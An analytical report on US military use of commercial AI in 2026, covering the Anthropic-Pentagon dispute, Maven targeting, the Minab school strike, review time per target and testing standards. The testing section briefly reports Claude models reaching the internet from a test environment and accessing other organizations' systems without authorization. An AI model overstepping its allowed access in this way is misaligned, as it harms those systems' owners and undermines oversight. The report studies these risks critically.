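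The main proposal in Congress is the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill of June 2026. Its ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons would apply to every vendor and remain in force when contracts change, which is what Tillipman wants from public law. The bill would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, which would address part of Anthropic's concern without giving any company a role in enforcement. These provisions cover only weapons, so mass surveillance, the other half of the dispute, would still depend on existing law and whatever each vendor negotiates.

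### What the government took back

The government regained the most control over permitted use. Anthropic lost its place as a Pentagon supplier when it insisted on two prohibitions, and OpenAI accepted limits that the government interprets. This counts against the strong claim that vendors determine the terms of delegation. Anthropic's refusal did not end a use that commanders wanted, because the Pentagon had a replacement agreement within hours. But the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude and ordered Anthropic to keep providing it in the meantime, which suggests that units already depended on it.

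A vendor can still influence permitted use by training refusals into a new model before the military sees it. The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives the Pentagon strong leverage against these refusals, because a company now risks exclusion if they cause trouble.

The government has regained only part of its control over when AI models are changed or withdrawn. With a model like Claude Gov, the Pentagon already decided when to install a new version, and the vendor could not remove the old one. NSPM-11 requires the same control over cloud services, but a presidential instruction does not relocate a company's servers or change its existing contracts.

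The dispute did little to settle how much human review a model's output should get. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare would have kept a person involved in the final decision to strike, but it set no standard for how carefully that person had to check a list of targets. Neither OpenAI's published terms nor the lawful-use clause sets such a standard. The amount of review therefore depends on Directive 3000.09 where it applies, and otherwise on each headquarters' usual practice.

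The California case showed that the military had more control over prior testing than the public contracts had suggested. The Pentagon and its cloud providers evaluate each Claude model with requests that resemble real work. Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests, but it chooses the training data and the behavior it rewards. NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to propose standard testing methods by October 3, which was also their deadline for being ready to adopt new models faster.

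## How American forces used commercial AI in 2026

On February 28, 2026, less than a day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. Sullivan (2026) notes in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* that American forces reportedly used Claude as the attack began. They accessed it through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform. Far more people tried commercial chatbots for office work on GenAI.mil, including more than a million service members, civilian employees and contractors, but the war put the most pressure on human review.

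### From sensor data to a strike order

A target list normally takes six steps, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), which follows an account by Shashank Joshi of The Economist. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets from satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources, along with "no-strike" lists of places such as schools. A specialist called a weaponeer matches targets with available munitions, and a lawyer tells the commander the possible consequences of each strike. Planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff turn the plan into orders for particular units.

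Maven shortens several of these steps. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into its version in 2024, and CSIS reports that the number has risen significantly since. Computer-vision models trained to recognize particular kinds of objects search the imagery and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Maven puts these detections on one map. Staff used to move them by hand among eight or nine systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

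Palantir connects language models to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. The platform lets analysts ask questions in plain English, upload documents for quick analysis or build assistants for recurring jobs. When the war began, these tools ran on Claude, because Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. The table separates Claude's reported work from that of the older software.

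| Step | Older software in Maven | Claude | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find objects in imagery | Computer vision detects and labels them | Language models can look for patterns across thousands of detections | Analysts confirm or correct the labels |
| Build the target list | Combines imagery, signals and military databases; can suggest targets | Scans and summarizes documents, points out items of interest | Intelligence staff maintain the target and no-strike lists |
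| Match a weapon to a target | An algorithm ranks options by time, distance and fuel | No direct role reported | A weaponeer and a lawyer advise the commander |
| Order the strike and assess damage | Sends the order and shows the results | May help staff query the results | Pentagon policy requires people to select every target |

According to Joshi, Claude coordinates Maven's other modules but does not recommend targets itself. The New York Times (2026) likewise reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The parts of Maven that combine data and assess damage are older than any large language model. A Pentagon programmer quoted in the press described a "Claude-based system" at the center of many operational decisions, but Defense One considers this the wrong way to understand Claude's role at CENTCOM.

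Other descriptions sound more dramatic because they cover the whole platform. According to The Decoder, the Washington Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. The Decoder also says the Guardian reported that the software used automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. If that is right, it matters more than anything Claude reportedly did, because software would be doing part of the lawyer's job.

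Claude can still cause harm in a secondary role, because its summaries can leave out an important line even when another program proposes the target. But there is no public evidence that Claude chose what American forces bombed.

### What the target figures measure

The two most widely quoted figures come from CENTCOM. According to Vision of Humanity, CENTCOM counted 1,000 targets struck by American forces on the first day and more than 13,000 by April 9. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, gives the same total for the first 38 days and links it to a White House statement. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) dates the 13,000 figure to one month into the war, about a week earlier than the other accounts do.

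The 13,000 targets over 38 days average about 340 a day, a third of the first day's number. The opening day was therefore exceptional, and planners had the most time to prepare for it. CSIS calls that day's number a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

An anonymous official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding a language model had raised it to 5,000. Steckler credits the second increase to Claude, which streamlined operators' work. The 5,000 figure is one official's estimate of capacity, and no published count of strikes in a day comes near it. If the estimate is even roughly right, the commercial language model accounted for most of the added capacity, although it did not detect targets. It saved time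 on reading, searching and moving between tasks.

All of these numbers measure output, and none includes the share of targets that were wrong or not worth hitting. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at Carnegie, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when speed and scale did not bring victory. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

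### How long a person could look at each target

The time available for human review depends on the number of targets and reviewers. The figures below illustrate that arithmetic and do not describe what CENTCOM did.

| Targets in a day | Time spent on each | Total review time | Reviewers on 12-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 minutes | 500 hours | About 42 |
| 1,000 | 20 seconds | Under 6 hours | 1, with half the shift left over |
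| 5,000 | 30 minutes | 2,500 hours | About 208 |

The American military employs thousands of people to gather and analyze intelligence, so commanders could have found the 42 reviewers needed to give every target on the first day a half-hour check. This becomes hard only if they cut staff because software saves labor. A cell of 20 people, the size the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used in its exercises with Maven, would have about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets if it did nothing else all day.

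No public figure shows how long reviewers spent on each target in Iran. The closest evidence is in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), whose sources included former military officials. They said that people would have reviewed planned targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and would normally have sent anything odd for a closer comparison of satellite images by computer vision. Their account doesn't establish how thorough this check was. Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, has said that AI lets planners do hours or days of work in seconds. His remark is about the planning that precedes human review, though it is sometimes read as a description of the review itself.

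The lack of a figure matters because a signature does not show whether approval took twenty seconds or thirty minutes. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, told Albergotti that people might come to rely too heavily on the machine's output and cut short their own review. His warning is credible because he helped build the program, but it is a prediction. Measuring automation bias in this campaign would require records of how often reviewers rejected a suggested target and how often they were right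 to do so, and the Pentagon has released neither. Testing CSIS's claim that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigor would require the same records.

### The strike on the school in Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults dead, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths. On March 11 The New York Times reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible.

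The mistake apparently began years before the war. The school building had once belonged to a neighboring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between them, but the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change and its records still listed the building as part of a military site. Yet satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and the school appeared in Iranian business listings. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reported that the military had also missed a note identifying the building as a school.

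Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources agreed and believed the compound had been on a list of planned targets that the United States had built over decades. Computer vision mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, and nobody needed it to find a base already on file. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake and that a simple internet search could have prevented it.

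Defense One interprets the same facts differently, concluding that Maven let targeting move faster than people could validate the data. It infers this from the outcome, but a record that had been wrong for a decade could have survived a slow campaign too. Later reporting gives the argument about speed some support. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency," staff had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

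If this account is accurate, the people involved did not trust a machine too much, since software prompted them to check and they went ahead without doing so. They may have been too busy to check. AI may have contributed by filling the target list faster than before, but commanders' decision to hit 1,000 targets in a day would also have made them busier. The public evidence does not separate these two causes or establish whether Maven or Claude handled this target. It supports blaming outdated records and a failure to verify them, but not the early claim that an AI model picked out a school.

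The military has made it hard to reach a firmer answer. CNN reported in July that leaders had not ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts go through all the relevant intelligence. A separate inquiry sent its findings to CENTCOM in April, but CNN's sources said the command had "locked down" the material, which could have helped officers still planning strikes avoid a repeat. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace the third stage and had taken longer because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

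Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the administration also ended a Pentagon program in 2025, before the war, that called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and deeper analysis of the risks to them before an attack. Current and former officials told Allam that the program would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. They were speaking generally, and the program might not have caught this error, but it was meant for work like checking who uses a building. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the strike violated the laws of war even if nobody meant to hit a school, because the military must take all feasible precautions. The people who plan and order an attack have that duty whatever software they use.

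The Pentagon responded by adding more software. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a brief second-hand summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use, but it still cannot correct the official databases.

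These changes suggest that the military can get its main AI contractor to alter the product when it wants to. The changes could also have prevented the error if someone had asked for them a year earlier. But people overrode the warnings they had before Minab, so another warning helps only if somebody has the time and the duty to act on it. The changes also create a new risk, because reviewers who expect the system to flag schools may take the absence of a flag as proof that no school is there.

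### Everyday use through GenAI.mil

Most of the Pentagon's AI users have nothing to do with targeting. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini, and the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force adopted the site as their preferred general AI service. It handles sensitive but unclassified information. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) and *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) report user figures from Pentagon officials.

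| Date | Development |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 | About 80,000 people in the department use generative AI, mostly on models built in-house |
| December 2025 | GenAI.mil opens with Gemini; about 3 million people are eligible |
| By April 2026 | Staff have built 100,000 agents |
| Early July 2026 | Almost 1.7 million people have used the site |
| August 31, 2026 | The Pentagon announces the addition of ChatGPT and Grok |
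| Late September 2026 | 1.7 million people have used it, about 500,000 of them heavily |

The total hardly changed between July and September. It counts everyone who has ever used the site, including people who tried it once, so the half million better show how much it has changed daily work. James Mazol, the deputy under secretary who gave that estimate, said they seem to use generative AI "pretty much every day." They are about one in six of those eligible, which is still a rapid change in nine months for an organization of that size.

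OpenAI's version, ChatGPT Mil, supports paperwork for planning, policy, logistics and administration. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave the example of filling out travel forms, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon advertised it as "a familiar commercial experience" built around chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot that users set up for particular jobs. Staff can therefore bring over their habits from using chatbots at home, including how much they usually check the output.

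One official quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) no longer lets subordinates into the office with a piece of work unless they have run it through AI at least once, partly to make them learn. This is a small example of how terms of delegation arise. The manager has made AI use compulsory for a whole team, and the rule as quoted does not require anyone to check the AI's output.

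Another official in the same article complained that the government site was far behind the civilian product. The official said that a personal Claude subscription at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official also said that users could not build agents on GenAI.mil, though the Pentagon had counted 100,000 of them in April. The two may have meant different things by "agent", which can be anything from a chatbot with saved instructions to a program that works through many steps unaided. The official was judging military software against a commercial product made by a company that the Pentagon had banned.

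Public information about training is sparse. In July a GenAI.mil task force taught Pacific Fleet sailors in Hawaii to build agents. The January strategy set no standard for checking a model's output, and the officials quoted since then have talked more about using the models than about checking them. In September, five months after an official announced the 100,000 agents, Stanley said the department was still looking at how to change its approach to integrating agents and mapping the work they do. On GenAI.mil, practice came before central guidance, as the weak form of the claim about commercial adoption would predict.

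A badly checked travel form does little harm, but Mazol said the department would extend the leading commercial models to its secret and top-secret networks and to its most restricted programs. An intelligence analyst may then use the same kind of chatbot to summarize reports on a possible target. It is reasonable to expect analysts to bring their office habits to this work, though nobody has yet shown that those who use chatbots for paperwork check target material less carefully. Cost may limit use before caution does. Stanley said of the rush to put AI into everything, "That scares me, mainly because of capacity." He wanted staff to choose the right size of model for each job.

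### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon kept using Claude in the war after designating its maker a supply chain risk, because it had no substitute ready on its classified networks. Under Secretary Emil Michael said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor." He said he could not just turn on a few other models, because installing one on a classified system takes far more work than running it on a public cloud.

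The work took about half a year. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the move was complete, that everything on Maven had changed over "months ago," and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The Pentagon had missed its own 180-day deadline of September 1, but the delay was short for a department that often needs years to change a computer system. The switch on Maven happened while American forces were still fighting Iran.

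Michael said the change had "been great." He reported that troops who had tried newer versions of ChatGPT on Maven liked it a lot better than Claude, and found Grok much faster than both. He had led the talks with Anthropic and written the case against it, so he was hardly neutral. His remarks also concern preference and speed, which don't show whether a model is accurate. An officer who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong had to learn the replacement's errors from scratch.

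Vendors adapted some of the replacements for government customers, as Anthropic had done with Claude Gov. Pentagon officials describe ChatGPT Mil as "tailored to warfighter needs." Tailoring can mean secure hosting and different menus, or further training that changes what the model will do. Further training could reduce refusals, but outsiders cannot tell from the published descriptions how ChatGPT Mil's refusals differ from the civilian product's.

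The episode showed that American forces depended moderately on Claude. Claude was an addition to Maven, whose older parts would have worked without it, though perhaps at a fifth of the pace if the anonymous official's figures are right. Several companies could supply something similar. The obstacle to switching was the time needed to connect and approve a new model, which should shrink now that the department has several vendors on its networks. Michael argued that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the lead in AI changes almost monthly.

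The Pentagon's dependence on Palantir is deeper, and it grew during the same months. Palantir advertises that its software works with many companies' models, and this compatibility lets the Pentagon replace a model while its staff keep using the same software. On March 9 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the defense budget. The Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management system for fiscal year 2027, according to CSIS. Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025, and Harper reported in September 2026 that it had more than 100,000. Each new user makes it harder for the Pentagon to drop Palantir the way it dropped Anthropic.

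### Rapid adoption in targeting, slow change elsewhere

Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, attributes the speed of military adoption to the incentives armed forces face. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that AI is a "normal" technology that will spread gradually, like electricity, because institutions are cautious and new systems are hard to fit into old routines. They exclude military AI from this argument because they think it has its own dynamics. Sullivan goes further and calls military AI "abnormal" because the pressures that slow adoption in a hospital or a bank are weak in the military or speed adoption up.

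Militaries fear that a rival will adopt a useful tool first, whereas doctors know their hospital may be sued if it adopts a bad diagnostic tool. Hegseth's January strategy added pressure from above by ordering officials to review the funding of exercises that failed to "meaningfully incorporate AI and autonomous capabilities." When a military tool fails, much of the harm falls on taxpayers and civilians near the target. A judge notices when a lawyer's chatbot invents a case, but secrecy means outsiders seldom learn why a bomb hit the wrong house. In September, for example, the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry into Minab.

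Sullivan's financial evidence is weaker. He argues from the maximum values of the four July 2025 contracts that the Pentagon will absorb losses no business would accept, but it initially committed only a small fraction of the maximum to OpenAI. Large companies also routinely try several AI vendors at once, as the Pentagon did.

Sullivan's most important argument applies even if the software makes no errors. The law of war allows some harm to civilians if it is not excessive compared with the military advantage of a strike, and commanders weigh this strike by strike. If a strike expected to kill one civilian passes this test, and software finds 1,000 such targets instead of 10, then 1,000 expected deaths are lawful instead of 10. Sullivan notes that Israel's military went from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day with AI tools. Even perfect review of each target would not solve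 this problem, because no reviewer has the job of adding up the deaths. He therefore wants legal duties to begin when developers design a system, and stronger review before anyone uses it.

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, thinks the military is still slow to change. As an example, he notes that the Army began work on a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on the final version in June 2025. His study sorts the obstacles to AI into eight groups, including technical limits, culture, bureaucracy, testing requirements and the difficulty of making systems work together. He argues that AI still consists mostly of narrow tools that help people process data, and that faster strikes in Iran have neither brought strategic success nor changed how America fights.

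The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Steckler's main case is the autonomous drone, which needs factories, batteries, new training and sensors that work in smoke. Maven needed network accounts and data that the military already had. Steckler accepts that software is easier to spread and that targeting may be easier to automate than other military work. So adoption has been faster where a commercial product could fit into an existing process than where the process had to change. Sullivan stresses rivalry and orders from the top, Steckler stresses institutional habits, and neither treats vendors as the main cause. But vendors did determine which tasks were easy to hand over first, because those were the tasks their products already did for civilian customers.

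Written guidance has changed least. Shanahan told Albergotti that finding the right balance between people and machines would be crucial to future training. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. The contributor to The Cove had made a similar complaint about Australian doctrine. Steckler warns that the military may not have time to redesign its doctrine and training if it waits for a major war.

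A manual on using Claude in Maven would have been out of date within months. Doctrine writers could avoid this problem by writing rules about the evidence for a target instead of the tool. For example, a rule could forbid anyone to approve a building as a target without comparing recent imagery with the older images on file. Such a rule would have required someone to look at the new walls in Minab, and it would have applied whether the military used Claude, ChatGPT or no language model.

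## Testing and safety standards for commercial AI in military use

A rule requiring officers to compare old and new imagery would still work after the Pentagon changed models, but officers would not learn from it how often the new model leaves something out. Someone has to measure that before the model reaches a headquarters. The company that builds a commercial model tests it before release, and the military that buys it may test it again. They look for different failures, and a model that does well on both sets of tests can still omit a clinic next door to a target.

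### What companies test and what militaries test

AI companies worry mainly that customers will misuse their models. Their testers ask a model for help with a nerve agent or a cyberattack, measure how useful the answers are, and check that the public version refuses. They also check whether models act outside their instructions. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization.

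A military worries more that the model will fail someone who is using it properly. The White House's NSPM-11 defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. To test the staff officer's chatbot against those definitions, a team could give it four hundred old intelligence reports on missile launchers whose locations the team already knows, and check whether it finds them. The team could then add forged reports like those an enemy might plant, and have ordinary staff officers use the tool late in a long shift.

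| Point of comparison | Company, before release | Military, before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Main worry | The user misuses the model, or the model acts outside its instructions | The model fails a legitimate user |
| Typical trial | A tester asks for help making a chemical weapon | An analyst asks for the main targets in reports with a known answer |
| Good result | The model refuses | The list is correct, and the analyst can trace each entry to a report |
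| Opponent | Someone trying to talk the model out of its limits | An enemy who plants false reports or attacks the network |
| Usually left out | Classified data, enemy deception, military users | Training data, dangerous capabilities, tasks nobody thought to test |

The company's tests leave things out because it has no classified reports to test on and most of its customers are not at war. The military, as a buyer, did not choose the training data and can try only a sample of requests, so a model that summarizes well may behave badly on a task that nobody tested. A mission test would also be unlikely to reveal that a model with network access might search for other systems, because the testers would be grading its answers.

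Officials also disagree about what a military test should measure. Plummer (2025) writes in *Four AI Policy Choices Policymakers Can’t Afford to Get Wrong* that the Pentagon wants "trustworthy" AI but hasn't settled who defines the word. Plummer, a former defense official, expects engineers and testers to emphasize technical security, such as protection against poisoned data. Operators would focus on whether troops are willing to use the system, while lawyers and policy staff would want explainability, human control and the ability to work with allies. The choice of definition affects how the models that replaced Claude are judged. Under Secretary Emil Michael's report that troops liked ChatGPT better would be good evidence under the operators' definition but weak evidence under the testers' or lawyers'.

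### Why frequent updates strain military testing

The military developed its testing methods for equipment that stays the same. Engineers freeze the design of a missile seeker, test it for months or years, and then field it for decades. If a part changes, they can usually work out which tests to repeat. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, call this approach "test now, deploy forever" and argue that generative models have made it obsolete because they do many tasks and change constantly. The Pentagon's earlier AI mostly did one task and stayed fixed.

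A new version of a language model is harder to test than a single new part of a system. Anthropic replaces the whole of Claude with each new version, so engineers can't test only the component that changed. The same model may also give different answers to the same question. Changes to the instructions a platform sends to the model, the filters around it or the databases it searches may also alter its answers, even when the model itself stays the same.

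Testing work increases with the number of suppliers. If each of the eight vendors on the Pentagon's classified networks released a model every three months, testers would receive a new one about every eleven days. Kane and Chaudhry write that the department had not added evaluation facilities, staff or legal capacity to match.

Lugo and Davis list the documents that an American military software program has to follow. The main instruction on test and evaluation dates from November 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. The Pentagon's AI office published detailed guidance on testing AI in 2024, but as a supplement. A program office that follows only the main instruction could therefore plan its tests of an AI system as if it were conventional software, such as a flight planner.

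### How many clean trials a low failure rate takes

Suppose testers want to know how often a model leaves out a fact that should have stopped a strike. If *p* is the chance of this in any one case and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent. At any higher failure rate, the testers would have seen at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time.

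For small *p*, solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives roughly *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent, testers need about 3,000 trials (3 ÷ 0.001) without a failure. If they see one failure, they need about 4,700 trials in all.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures expected at that rate in 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
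| 10% | About 30 | 100 |
| 1% | About 300 | 10 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | 1 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | 0.1 |

American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. If a model had helped with every one of them after completing 300 test trials without a serious omission, its testers could not have ruled out ten serious omissions that day. Ten is an upper limit based on the test results, not an estimate, and the true number might have been zero.

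Running 3,000 trials is feasible for one task. If an expert needs ten minutes to grade each answer, grading takes 500 hours, or a little over three weeks for four people, which would fit within the 30 days that Hegseth's January strategy allows. But staff use a general-purpose model for many tasks. Testing twenty tasks in the same time would require 60,000 trials and eighty graders, who would have to start again when the next version arrived.

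The arithmetic also holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testers learn little more from three thousand variations on a hundred old reports than from the hundred reports themselves. Results on cases from the Persian Gulf may not predict results in the Pacific, and an enemy who has found a weakness will exploit it repeatedly.

Testers can save some labor by running the old and new models on the same stored cases and having people examine only the cases where the answers differ. Software can grade questions that have one correct answer. But stored cases lose their value if the vendor has seen them. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with AI companies let it share test data with them, and a model trained on that data could pass the test without being any better at the work. The military therefore needs a supply of new cases that it doesn't share with vendors.

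### Evidence on reliability, and what changes without refusals

There is little public evidence on how reliably language models perform military tasks. Kane and Chaudhry rely on a civilian benchmark, HalluLens, which measures how often models hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact. They report that frontier models hallucinated on roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. When asked about things that do not exist, models invented an answer up to 94 percent of the time.

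These rates do not measure Maven's error rate. HalluLens appeared in April 2025, before the models the Pentagon was installing in late 2026. Its short questions also test a model's recall, whereas an analyst usually gives the model reports to read. Working from reports is easier in one respect, because they contain the facts, but the model can make a different error by omitting a crucial detail.

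The questions about nonexistent things are closer to military work. An analyst might mistype a unit's name, or an enemy might invent a brigade and send fake radio messages from it. A good assistant would report that it can find no record of the unit instead of making up a commander and a location. Military testers could copy this design by mixing fictional units with real ones. The results would be more useful than the HalluLens figures because they would come from the reports and software that staff use.

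The Pentagon asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates," though OpenAI says it rejected the clause. If a company does train a model to refuse less, its published misuse results for the public version no longer describe the model the military receives. The military's version would answer requests that the public one blocks, so the military would have to control misuse in other ways, such as limiting who has access and logging what they ask.

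The same training could also make a model less likely to acknowledge that it lacks information. Models decline requests for at least two reasons: their developers trained them not to help with something, or they lack the information to answer. Rewarding a model for always producing an answer may weaken both habits. The customer would then get a model that is more likely to rank targets but also more likely to describe a brigade that does not exist. Developers can try to separate the two habits in training, but the buyer won't know whether they succeeded without running the same cases on both versions, including some where the correct answer is that the reports lack the information.

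Fewer refusals can also make a tool more reliable. A model that won't summarize a report because it describes casualties fails a legitimate user, possibly in the middle of an operation. Military tests should therefore measure both how often the model refuses lawful requests and how often it complies when it should have stopped. A contract that sets a target only for refusals gives the vendor a reason to neglect the other error.

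### Testing cuts, waivers and the overdue methods

The American military took on this work while reducing its capacity to test. The cuts the Brennan Center reported and the rollback of testing requirements Gledhill warned of mostly concerned weapons rather than chatbots. But a department that wanted to start testing language models seriously would look to the same offices for experienced staff.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell which tests Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board has waived. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticize the department's testing, think many of the barriers were long overdue for removal, but they object that nothing replaced them. The department had set a July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, which should have produced evidence that the systems worked in near-operational conditions. It missed the deadline and, by mid-August, had not commented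 on the projects' status.

NSPM-11 was supposed to fill part of the gap. The White House ordered the defense secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the director of national intelligence to submit standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI within 120 days, by October 3, 2026. As of early December there was no public sign of the methods. They may still exist, because the order required the officials to send them to two White House advisers for review, at suitable levels of classification, and called for publication only "where appropriate." A vendor with clearance might already be following them, but an outside researcher can't check whether they include anything like the 3,000 trials.

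Kane and Chaudhry object that NSPM-11 makes assurance one of its four pillars without naming a responsible office or providing money. That is true of the testing itself, but the memorandum does name the officials who must write the methods. The choice of the NSA may affect the result because the agency specializes in protecting systems and their data, which matches the engineers' definition of trustworthiness in Plummer's list. It has less reason to measure how often a summary omits a clinic. The White House also asked for a plan that includes an AI test range for national security uses, but made the range conditional on funding from Congress.

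The most specific new rules cover software written with AI rather than commercial AI itself. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software" that took effect on September 8, 2026. The instruction classes AI-written code as "unverified input." Developers remain fully accountable for such code and must review it for security flaws, safety problems and subtle bugs before adding it to a program. A person must approve any AI-generated change to a function that matters for security or safety. Projects must also record which models, versions and important datasets they used to generate or test software.

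Some of the instruction applies to every AI-enabled capability. The military organization responsible must assess the risks of the particular use, verify before deployment that performance meets its benchmarks, and keep monitoring those benchmarks during operation. These rules address weaknesses in tracing model versions and noticing performance declines, which Lugo and Davis found in guidance they had collected in November 2025. Harper reports no common benchmark or maximum error rate, so each organization apparently still chooses its own.

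The Pentagon's rule on AI-written code is stricter than any public American rule on reviewing an AI-written list of targets. It requires programmers to treat a model's work as unverified and to get a person's approval for anything that affects safety. A staff officer reviewing a ranked target list is subject to the law of war and perhaps to Directive 3000.09, but neither classes the list as unverified or prescribes what the officer must look for. The difference probably exists because software engineers had been reviewing one another's code for decades before AI began to write it, so the Pentagon could extend an existing practice.

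### Whether speed can be a safety measure

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing fast adoption. Supporters can dispute that this trades away safety. The White House argues in the memorandum that AI can protect troops and enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians. If so, delaying adoption also harms troops and civilians.

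Delaying a switch to a more accurate model can lead to avoidable errors. Suppose the old model omits a critical fact in 0.4 percent of cases and the new one in 0.2 percent, and that forces strike 340 targets a day, the average in the first 38 days of the war with Iran. Keeping the old model for another 30 days would then cause about 20 additional omissions. Early use can also reveal failures that testers did not anticipate, and a military used to frequent updates can correct them sooner.

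The calculation holds only if the new model is better at this particular task, which higher scores on mathematics or coding don't establish. If its omission rate were 0.6 percent, early fielding would add 20 omissions instead of preventing them. Kane and Chaudhry add that compressed evaluation defeats its own purpose, because operators learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then work around it in the field. Operators may also trust such a model too much, which would be worse.

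By conventional statistical standards, distinguishing a 0.2 percent failure rate from a 0.4 percent rate takes nearly 12,000 trials of each model. A military that insisted on that much testing for every task would never install a current model. But it can wait longer for some tasks than for others. A headquarters could let staff use a new model for routine summaries in the first month while the old model continued to support targeting. It could also run the new model in the background on the same reports as the old one and compare the results. Hegseth's 30-day rule allows this. The military would need to control when the old model is retired and have staff available to review the comparison.

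### Legal reviews of weapons that keep changing

A new military system may also need a legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that are studying, developing or acquiring a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it would break international law. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

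A single review suits a rifle better than a system that learns. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), by Anke Allenhöfer, argues that a state must review a system again when its functions or qualities change beyond a certain threshold. Allenhöfer does not specify the threshold, and it is difficult to set. Replacing the model that ranks targets should probably trigger a new review, even if the interface looks the same, but a security patch to the login page should not. A sensible rule might require a new review whenever the system's error rate on a fixed set of legally important test cases, such as hospitals and schools, changes by more than a stated amount.

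Much of the information for such a review belongs to the vendor. Allenhöfer therefore wants states' supply contracts to require the manufacturer to cooperate with repeated reviews and make requested changes. The company would then have to remain compliant throughout the contract. But a vendor that sells the same model to millions of civilians may refuse to change it for one army, or may offer a separate version that soon falls behind the civilian one.

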